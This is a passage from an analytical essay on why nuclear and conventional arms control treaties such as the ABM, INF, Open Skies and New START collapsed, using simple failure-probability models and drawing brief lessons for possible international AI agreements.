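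Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the formal notice, in which the American government observed that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. The government also stated that since 1972 states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or tried to, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It had therefore concluded that the United States must defend its national territory against missiles, which the treaty forbade.

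A strict judge might have rejected the notice's claim of "extraordinary events", since the trends it described had developed over three decades. Bush also cited the attacks of 11 September, but the attackers had used airliners, which a missile defence would not have stopped. No judge ruled on the notice, and Russia did not dispute the American right to leave. Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw from*, 2001). The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, after the treaty had been in force for 29 years and eight months (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*).

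The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build a national missile defence, not because it was worried about Russian cheating, so better verification would not have saved the treaty. A member of an AI agreement with the same withdrawal clause could trust the inspectors completely and still leave to build the forbidden system. Six months' notice was comfortable for Russia, since a missile defence takes years to build, but it could be dangerously short for AI.

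### Did withdrawal cause an arms race?

Bush argued that the treaty belonged to a hostile relationship that no longer existed. Events at first supported him, as the American withdrawal did not quickly set off a race to build more warheads. He had already pledged to reduce the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 operationally deployed strategic warheads, and the United States and Russia agreed to reductions in a new treaty in 2002. They agreed on further limits in 2010 and completed those reductions in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service.

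Putin's calm response is weaker evidence. He wanted good relations with Washington and had just lost an argument, so he had good reason to play down the damage. The Bush administration also had an interest in welcoming his assurance that Russia was not under threat, as it did in the White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). The withdrawal also did some immediate damage to arms control. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) shows that Russia's parliament had made American withdrawal a ground for leaving START II, a treaty on nuclear reductions. START II never entered into force.

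Critics of the withdrawal point to the weapons Russia later built. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a manoeuvring hypersonic glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. All three could get around missile defences, and he described the new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal and the defences that followed it. The sixteen-year gap between the withdrawal and his presentation is consistent with this explanation, because such weapons take a long time to develop.

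But Putin also had a motive to blame Washington for weapons that his armed forces may have wanted anyway. The glide vehicle grew out of Soviet research in the 1980s, when the ABM Treaty was still in force. If SDI prompted that research, Moscow was reacting to American defence plans well before the United States withdrew. The reaction to SDI is also easy to exaggerate. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig uses official Soviet documents to show that the programme caused serious concern in Moscow but was not decisive in advancing arms control. Comparable Russian documents from the years after 2001 would help settle how much the withdrawal mattered.

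The defenders are therefore right about the number of weapons, at least until 2018, and the critics are probably right that American defences influenced the kinds of weapons Russia built. Neither result is much evidence of what a large national defence would do, because the American one is small. The United States has deployed only 44 land-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed, although the treaty would not have let it use them to protect the whole country. Russia, with well over a thousand deployed warheads, did not need more to overcome so small a defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a far more ambitious missile shield, now called Golden Dome, which may be a much harder test. The Congressional Research Service says it may affect future arms control talks with Russia and China.

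## The INF Treaty, alleged cheating and a rival outside the treaty

Like the ABM Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended lawfully, after the United States gave six months' notice. But this time the United States had been accusing Russia of cheating for more than four years. It also had a reason to leave that didn't involve Russia, because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of the missiles that the two members had given up.

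### What the treaty eliminated

Under the treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Each country could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, or 2,692 in all. No earlier treaty had banned a whole category of weapon that both countries had already deployed and considered vital.

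Each government declared its missiles and the sites where it kept them. Inspectors could visit declared bases, depots, repair shops and test sites, sometimes at short notice, and each country could keep a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile factories. Inspectors had no right to look anywhere else. The inspections stopped in May 2001, ten years after the two countries finished destroying the missiles, although the ban had no end date. After that, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

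### How two legal tests could hide an illegal missile

The dispute concerned the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The fullest public account of the American charge came in November 2018 from the head of US intelligence, Daniel Coats. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, said that Russia had probably begun developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s, and had then exploited an exception in the treaty. A country could test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, whatever its range. In Coats's account, Russia did the following:

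1. It flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as it could lawfully have done with a naval missile.
2. It flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as it could lawfully have done with a short-range army missile.
3. It combined the results, and so had a missile that could fly to a banned range from a mobile launcher.

Neither kind of flight looked illegal by itself, so American analysts had to establish that Russia had used the same missile in both. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that this partly explains why the Obama administration never published a "smoking gun". It also helps to explain how slowly the case moved, as dates from the Congressional Research Service show:

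| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins testing the missile |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile, according to press reports |
| November 2017 | The United States publicly names the missile |

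American officials had three and a half years to respond between confronting Russia and the missile's deployment, but nothing they did in that time changed Russia's course. In December 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, an under secretary of state, told Congress that exposure was constraining the Russian programme, but Russia deployed the missile a year later.

### What the public could know

People without a security clearance had very little evidence to assess. The State Department's reports from 2014 to 2016 neither named the missile nor described the evidence. Officials later said that they had privately given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Even Coats's statement contained no flight data that an independent expert could check.

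Russia's defence was also weak. Russia denied everything until the United States named the missile, then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it had a banned range. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said Russia had tested it to its maximum range in September 2017 and it had flown less than 480 kilometres. But the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, so one short flight could not prove compliance. Coats said Russia refused to answer questions about the longer flights from the fixed launcher.

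Both governments had reasons to keep their evidence secret. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Russia claimed the United States had made up the charge to learn more about Russian missiles. Coats claimed that Russia kept asking for details to find out how the United States had detected the violation. Russia might well have wanted the same details if it were innocent, and the United States would have hesitated to share even good intelligence.

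NATO's position is probably the best outside evidence for the American charge. In October 2018 its secretary general said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment", but that December its foreign ministers accepted the charge outright. They relied heavily on American briefings, so they weren't independent judges, but they had a reason to be sceptical because many of their governments wanted to keep the treaty.

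Russia made three charges of its own. Two concerned the missiles that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests and American armed drones, which Russia said met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States had fairly good answers to both. The treaty allowed booster rockets that nobody had tested as weapons, and a drone, unlike a cruise missile, returns after an attack.

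Russia's charge about American launchers in Europe was harder to dismiss. American missile defence interceptors in Romania use a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States replied that the treaty covered only launchers for ground-launched missiles, and that the Romanian version lacked the software and fire-control hardware for Tomahawks. The software and hardware may indeed have been missing, but Russia could not check this from outside. The Congressional Research Service notes that other arms control agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, and that the INF Treaty did not.

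### Why the commission could not settle it

The treaty had set up a Special Verification Commission for disputes of this kind. Either country could call a meeting, which the other had to attend, but any resolution required both to agree. In November 2016, a few weeks before the reported deployment, the United States called a meeting in Geneva, the commission's first since 2000. Neither that meeting nor another in December 2017 achieved anything.

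The commission might have helped if both governments had wanted to clear up a misunderstanding. They could have reviewed the flight data together or agreed on new procedures for doubtful tests. But Russia held the data and would not admit there was anything to explain, and the inspections that might have produced other evidence had ended fifteen years earlier.

In January 2019, the two countries made a last attempt to settle the dispute. Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach a banned range, if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused because inspecting a missile would not establish how far it could fly. It insisted that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers. Russia then showed a missile canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, but no American or NATO official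 came.

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar had also lasted years, but satellite images could show where the radar stood and which way it faced. A cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight and flight path, which are much easier to hide.

### China's missiles

While the United States and Russia argued, China was outside the treaty and could build the missiles it banned. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in February 2018 that more than 90 per cent of China's ground-based missiles would violate the treaty, as Asia Times reported. He told a senator that he had no missiles in the banned range, according to Fox News' *Adm. Harris*.

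The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF* quotes a slightly higher figure from a congressional commission, which put China's force at more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles. American officials thought about 95 per cent of them would break the treaty if China belonged to it. That is roughly 1,900 missiles, slightly more than the Soviet Union had destroyed.

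These estimates of what China had built don't measure how much the treaty hurt the United States, which could still aim missiles at China from ships and aircraft. In the same article, the analyst Gregory Kulacki points out that the American nuclear arsenal was more than ten times the size of China's, and that Chinese strategists already believed the United States had superior conventional forces. Supporters of withdrawal replied that air bases in the region were vulnerable and that ships were needed for other missions. Land-based missiles in Japan or the Philippines would have eased both problems, but nobody knew whether either country would accept them.

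Countries outside the treaty had worried Russia even earlier. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* reports that Russia had tentatively raised the idea of withdrawing by March 2005. In 2007 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That October the two governments supported opening the treaty to other countries, but none joined. China had little reason to, since it would have had to scrap nearly all its ground-based missiles while the United States and Russia kept their much larger nuclear arsenals.

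### The end of the treaty and of the moratorium

On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian violation and China's absence. In December his secretary of state gave Russia 60 days to comply. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019 and suspended its obligations, and Russia suspended its own the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August, after 31 years in force.

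On 18 August, sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 kilometres. It fired the missile from a Mk-41 launcher, though the Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania. The United States could test so soon partly because the treaty had banned production and flight tests but not research. The Pentagon had begun that research in 2017 to put pressure on Russia, but preparing for the treaty's collapse also made it easier for the United States to leave.

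Russia announced that it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles until American ones appeared in Europe, as a deputy foreign minister recalls in Mail.ru News' *МИД РФ заявил о готовности обсуждать с США вопрос размещения ракет*. If Coats was right, Russia had already fielded several battalions of the 9M729, so the moratorium was partly untrue from the start. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia proposed a mutual version in December 2021, under which neither country would place such missiles abroad or anywhere at home within range of the other's territory.

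Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. The foreign ministry cited American plans to station Typhon and Dark Eagle missiles in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). By then Russia had fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine. On 30 December 2025 it announced that the Oreshnik had entered active service in Belarus, where President Lukashenko expected up to ten systems (GZH's *Rússia diz que mísseis Oreshnik, com capacidade nuclear, entraram em serviço ativo* (2025)). Belarus had been bound by the INF Treaty as a successor to the Soviet Union.

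### Would the treaty have survived without cheating, China or hostility?

If Russia had not cheated, or the United States had not believed that it had, the treaty would probably have lasted beyond 2019. The accusation won over NATO governments, and in December 2017 a senior American official still called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability". But it might not have lasted much longer. John Bolton, who later became Trump's national security adviser, argued in a 2014 article he co-wrote that the treaty had been obsolete even before Russia cheated. The United States had also left the ABM Treaty without accusing anyone of a violation.

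Without China's missiles, the United States would have had much less to gain by leaving. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, and the United States could have responded with missiles on ships and aircraft. Leaving would also have freed Russia to deploy openly. The United States might therefore have kept obeying the treaty for some years, leaving it formally in force but not effectively restraining Russia. By October 2018, however, Mattis was calling the situation "untenable".

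General hostility between Russia and the West explains less of the INF Treaty's collapse than Russia's alleged cheating or China's missiles. Time lists the treaty among several arms agreements that broke down as that tension grew. But Russia was already asking about withdrawal in 2005, and according to Coats's dates it was developing the missile at about that time, long before it annexed Crimea in 2014. Better relations might still have saved the treaty later, perhaps by turning the offers of January 2019 into proper mutual inspections, but they would not have removed China's missiles.

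The alleged cheating was therefore probably the main reason the treaty ended when it did, while China strongly influenced whether the United States wanted to save it. The two causes may be connected. If Russia built the 9M729 partly because its neighbours had similar missiles, countries outside the treaty also helped cause the alleged cheating. Coats thought Russia mainly wanted to threaten Europe, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

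A simple model shows how an outsider and an unresolved charge can work together. Suppose a member stays in a treaty as long as

pR + L > G

Here R is the value of the other member's restraint, p is the perceived chance that the other member is complying, L is the political cost of leaving, and G is what the member would gain from having the banned weapons. An outsider's build-up raises G. A charge of cheating lowers p, and it also lowers L, because allies will more readily forgive an exit that they can blame on somebody else. With invented numbers, and R fixed at 6:

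| Case | p | L | pR + L | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider, no charge | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | Stay |
| Outsider only | 1 | 4 | 10 | 9 | Stay |
| Charge only | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Stay |
| Both | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Leave |

A serious enough accusation of cheating, or a strong enough rival outside the treaty, could end a treaty by itself. But the rival's forces can grow for decades, and as they grow, a less serious accusation is enough to end the treaty. The treaty's failure rate could therefore rise even while its members comply, and an accusation that it would have survived in its tenth year might end it in its thirtieth.

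## Open Skies, New START and the spread of exits

In May 2020, nine months after the INF Treaty ended, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Treaty on Open Skies. Russia left in December 2021. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Counting the ABM Treaty, four agreements ended or lost both countries as members in under twenty-four years, which suggests that each exit may make the next more likely.

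### Open Skies loses both powers

Open Skies did not limit any weapon. Its 34 members gave up the right to close their airspace to one another, so that each could photograph the others' armed forces from unarmed aircraft. Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* sets out the procedure:

1. The observing country gives at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives.
2. At least 24 hours before take-off it submits a flight plan, which may cross any part of the host's territory.
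3. The host can ask for changes only on grounds of safety or logistics.
4. The host receives a copy of the pictures, and every other member can buy them.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, each member had to accept a yearly quota of observation flights over its territory, set roughly by its size. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. Members flew more than 1,500 missions between 2002, when the treaty entered into force, and 2019. The United States and Russia needed the treaty least because they had satellites that could take better pictures, while many other members had none.

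The United States complained that Russia was blocking flights around Kaliningrad and along the Georgian border, according to DW's *US officially withdraws from Open Skies treaty* (2020). Russia denied any violation. The American exit took effect on 22 November 2020, two months before Joe Biden, who had condemned it, became president. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, proposed that the other members stop the treaty's clock at one minute to midnight on 21 November so that Biden could revoke the notice. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea but did not adopt it.

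Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but American allies could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia demanded written promises that the remaining members would keep their pictures of Russia from the Americans and allow flights over American bases in Europe. The treaty's commission was due to discuss this in late January 2021, but on 22 December Russia asked for binding acceptance by 1 January. Sixteen European members refused but offered to keep talking. Russia announced in January that it was starting to withdraw, gave formal notice in June and left on 18 December 2021.

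For some months Russian officials said they might reconsider leaving if the United States rejoined the treaty. Trump had withdrawn simply by giving notice, but Biden needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin, unless he bypassed it or argued that Trump's withdrawal had been illegal. His administration told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message", and in May 2021 it told Russia that it would not return.

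The American exit from the Open Skies Treaty probably caused the Russian one. Russia gave it as the reason for leaving, and had been making good use of the treaty, with 646 flights over other members against 449 over its own territory, according to Xinhua's *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty* (2021). But Russia was not desperate to stay, since it set a ten-day deadline over the holidays and refused in advance any special procedure to ease the Americans' return.

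The other 32 members kept the treaty in force, but it had lost most of its use. The Russian foreign ministry calculated that it now covered about 80 per cent less territory (TASS, 2021). Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over each other.

### New START wears away

New START (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers at a combined 800, so that neither country could keep a large reserve ready for a breakout. The warhead limit was looser than it looked, because each bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 to 20.

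Under New START, each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. The treaty was then less than a year from expiring, and the Trump administration had not decided whether to extend it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) reports that officials had refused to discuss with senators what would follow if it lapsed. On 3 February 2021, two weeks after taking office and days before the treaty was due to expire, Biden agreed to extend it by the maximum five years (Tandon, *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty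 With Russia as Rifts Rise*, 2021).

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia did not withdraw, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. For its last three years the treaty depended largely on each government's word and on satellite observation. It expired on 5 February 2026.

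New START's failure could be dated to 2020, when on-site inspections stopped, to 2023, when Russia suspended its participation, or to 2026, when the treaty expired. The United States and Russia may still be showing restraint, since the expiry did not in itself add warheads to any missile. If either country did load more, the other would now find it harder to tell.

### Why doing nothing was enough

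New START had a withdrawal clause much like the ABM Treaty's, with three months' notice instead of six, but neither country used it. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, and Washington did not reply. Letting New START end this way required less of the United States than leaving the ABM Treaty, for which it had to act and defend its reasons.

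Unlike a treaty of unlimited duration, which continues until a party acts to end it, a fixed-term treaty expires unless all parties act to renew it. If two governments each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being willing and able to renew when the term ends, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of renewal. For a five-year term, that is equivalent to a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year, before counting cheating or withdrawal.

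Extending New START in 2021 was relatively easy because the treaty provided for an extension, so Biden did not need a Senate vote. But the treaty allowed only one. By 2026 the choice was between an informal promise and a new treaty, which would have needed the Senate's consent.

Fixed terms have advantages, because governments may accept limits for ten years that they would refuse to accept permanently, and a deadline can force them to negotiate. START I expired in December 2009, and New START replaced it fourteen months later. The 2002 warhead treaty was still in force during that gap. When New START expired in 2026, there was no successor and no older treaty to fall back on.

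### After the expiry

Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that arms control without China was impossible because its arsenal was growing so fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. China had more than 600 warheads, and Rubio expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and China says they should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits.

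Russia wants any broader talks to cover the British and French arsenals. A treaty among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would be worth more than New START, but any of the five could block it. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be about 33 per cent.

It is unclear whether the two governments reached even an informal understanding. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on. But Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension" (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*), though he said both countries wanted talks soon. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw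 no point in making further proposals. In October, Peskov called the situation "extremely dangerous" (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of their three countries' leaders. The last of the four points in their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, which also reports that Trump and Xi agreed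 on the value of guardrails for AI. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* describes a more concrete proposal from Xi for a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. It would help them manage a crisis but would not limit their arsenals.

### Did one exit lead to another?

Treaties can fail close together because of contagion, in which one exit makes another more likely, or because of a common cause, such as a war that strains all of them. Contagion should affect even countries that the common cause does not. It should also weaken if the first country rejoins its treaty, while a common cause would continue to strain the others.

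START II is weak evidence that treaty exits spread. The United States and Russia signed it in 1993, and it would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, on which Russia relied heavily. Russia's parliament had tied START II to the ABM Treaty, and on 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. But START II had not entered into force in the nine years since it was signed, and the withdrawal gave its many opponents in Moscow an excuse to drop it.

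The Soviet Union had warned that an American exit from the ABM Treaty could justify leaving START I. When the United States did exit, Russia stayed in START I and negotiated further limits in 2002. Of the two treaties affected by the American exit, only START II, which Russia had never fully accepted, collapsed.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, objecting to NATO's expansion and to NATO governments' refusal to ratify an updated version while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Most of the other members kept to the limits for another sixteen years, which suggests that one exit does not easily lead to others. Russia completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and NATO announced the same day that its members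 in the treaty would suspend it. They were responding directly to Russia's withdrawal, but the war had already removed any reason they had to wait.

New START's extension is also evidence against strong contagion, because it came only ten weeks after the United States left Open Skies. The exits from the INF Treaty and Open Skies had a common cause, the Trump administration, which was also considering letting New START lapse. After an election replaced that administration, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years.

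### Landmines and cluster munitions

Five countries left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, within two months of one another, the first withdrawals in its history. The defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025), and Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The three Baltic states submitted their notices together on 27 June. According to the mine-clearance charity MAG, their exits took effect on 27 December, with Finland's due on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

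All five countries border Russia and cited the growing military danger from it, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). This suggests a common cause, as does the fact that no country far from Russia followed them out of the treaty, which had 166 members before the withdrawals. Lebanon joined during a conflict, bringing membership to 162, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

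The war can't be the whole explanation, though, because Norway also borders Russia and stayed, and because Russia's full-scale invasion was already three years old when the ministers made their recommendation. In the model used above for the INF Treaty, the war raised each government's gain from having mines, and leaving as a group made the exit less politically damaging for each. Finland might have hesitated to leave if no other Nordic or Baltic country had. Exits may therefore have spread within the threatened group but not beyond it.

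Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits weapons that scatter small bomblets. Its exit took effect on 6 March 2025, less than two weeks before the ministers' statement on mines. None of the other four countries had ever joined that convention, so the fact that they didn't leave it is not evidence for or against contagion. Lithuania's example may have made a second departure easier to consider, but fear of Russia would explain both.

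Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw as its neighbours did, because the Mine Ban Treaty does not let a country leave during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty instead. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either. The restriction on withdrawal has kept Ukraine a member in law, but Ukraine has still produced new mines and used them, including some that it drops from drones.

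The departures will probably have large effects. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and may export some to allies, while Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Exports would give other governments a cheap supply of a weapon that the treaty had made hard to buy, and so create a new way for departures to spread.

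### Why several treaties can be less safe than they look

Suppose any one of three treaties is enough to contain a danger, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a decade. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. Now suppose a severe crisis has a 15 per cent chance of occurring in the decade and would give each treaty a 50 per cent chance of failing. To keep each treaty's overall chance of failing at 10 per cent, its chance of failing without a crisis must be about 3 per cent.

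| Outcome over the decade | Independent failures | Failures linked by a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A particular treaty fails | 10% | 10% |
| All three treaties fail | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| All four fail, if governments add another | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| None of the three fails | 73% | 80% |

The link makes total failure about nineteen times as likely, although no single treaty has become weaker. A fourth treaty would cut the risk by nine-tenths if failures were independent, but it only halves the risk here, because in a crisis it has the same even chance of failing as the others. (Estimating a failure rate from past treaties runs into the same difficulty, since several exits with one cause are not several independent pieces of evidence.)

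In the last row of the table, however, every treaty is essential, so a single failure brings disaster. Linked failures are then slightly better than independent ones because they are concentrated in fewer decades. Agreements on AI chips and AI research might both be essential in this way if a country could do enough damage by breaking either one.

Contagion also makes each treaty more likely to fail. Suppose two treaties each have a 10 per cent chance of failing on their own, and the failure of one gives the other a 50 per cent chance of following. The chance that both fail rises from 1 to 10 per cent, and each treaty's own chance of failing rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. Negotiators can limit this kind of contagion by avoiding conditions that tie one treaty to another, like the one Russia's parliament attached to START II. They can also agree beforehand who may see the inspection data if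 a member leaves, which the Open Skies members tried to settle only after the United States had left. Neither precaution would protect a set of treaties from a war between their members.

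## Nuclear testing and restraint that never became binding

Most of the treaties described so far took legal effect before they failed. The 1996 ban on nuclear testing has never taken effect, but the five oldest nuclear powers have not announced a nuclear explosion since the year they signed it. An earlier pause in testing, which also lacked a binding agreement, collapsed in less than three years.

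### Parallel pledges, 1958 to 1961

According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, and at the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping its tests. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection.

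President Eisenhower made his offer the day after the experts finished. His *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) proposed talks from 31 October and promised to stop testing for a year from that date unless the Soviet Union resumed. The United States would then renew the pause a year at a time if inspections were working and wider disarmament talks were making progress. Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to the pause, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a US Energy Department history. All three countries rushed through final tests, and the Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) said that the continued Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off "for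 the time being".

The pause therefore consisted of separate statements, with no common text and no inspectors. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pledges to 31 December, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did, as Time reported. Two days before the deadline, Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse, saying in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was now "free to resume" but would announce any tests in advance. The pause lasted another twenty months without an American promise to keep it. Neither superpower wanted the blame for testing first, and American intelligence analysts thought that in early 1961 Soviet leaders were waiting for the United States to test first.

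France had never joined the pause. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. These tests met the condition in the Soviet pledge only on a loose reading, because France was starting to test, not resuming. In September 1961 Khrushchev complained to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the world had stayed calm about the French tests, according to the Soviet *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He also said that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than the West and that the inspections the Americans wanted amounted to espionage.

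The French tests were probably more of an excuse than a cause. A US intelligence estimate, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), doesn't list them among the Soviet motives, though US analysts may have been reluctant to blame an ally. They thought the Soviet military wanted to develop missile defences and better warheads, and that the crisis over West Berlin also gave Khrushchev a political reason to test.

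### How the Soviet Union prepared

At a meeting of senior officials on 22 November 1961, Herbert Scoville of the CIA estimated how long the Soviet preparations had taken. The minutes are in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. His estimates fit the intelligence analysts' view that work at the test sites had been under way "for many months". They also fit AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, which describes a Kremlin meeting in July 1961 where Khrushchev announced his decision and only the bomb designer Andrei Sakharov openly objected.

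| Soviet step | Began | Time before the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | 1958 | Nearly three years |
| Logistics for the series | Spring 1961 | Three to six months |
| Decision to test, and heavy build-up in the north | July 1961 | One to two months |
| Public announcement | 30 August 1961 | About two days |

The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence learned of the announcement before the broadcast, but only in time for officials to start drafting a reply. The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in the 65 days from 1 September, according to Ogle's foreword. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists 59 for all of 1961 and 79 for 1962. Its 1961 count is probably higher partly because it includes small tests that outsiders missed. Khrushchev had told Nehru that the largest bomb would be 20 megatons, equivalent to 20 million tons of TNT. On 30 October the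 Soviet Union exploded a bomb of 58 megatons, according to Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005) in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*.

The United States was poorly prepared to respond because it had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. It managed an underground test in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. Underground testing was slow and gave poorer measurements, so the Soviet Union gained a lead of more than half a year in the most useful kind of test. By the end of 1962 the two countries had carried out more than 200 tests between them.

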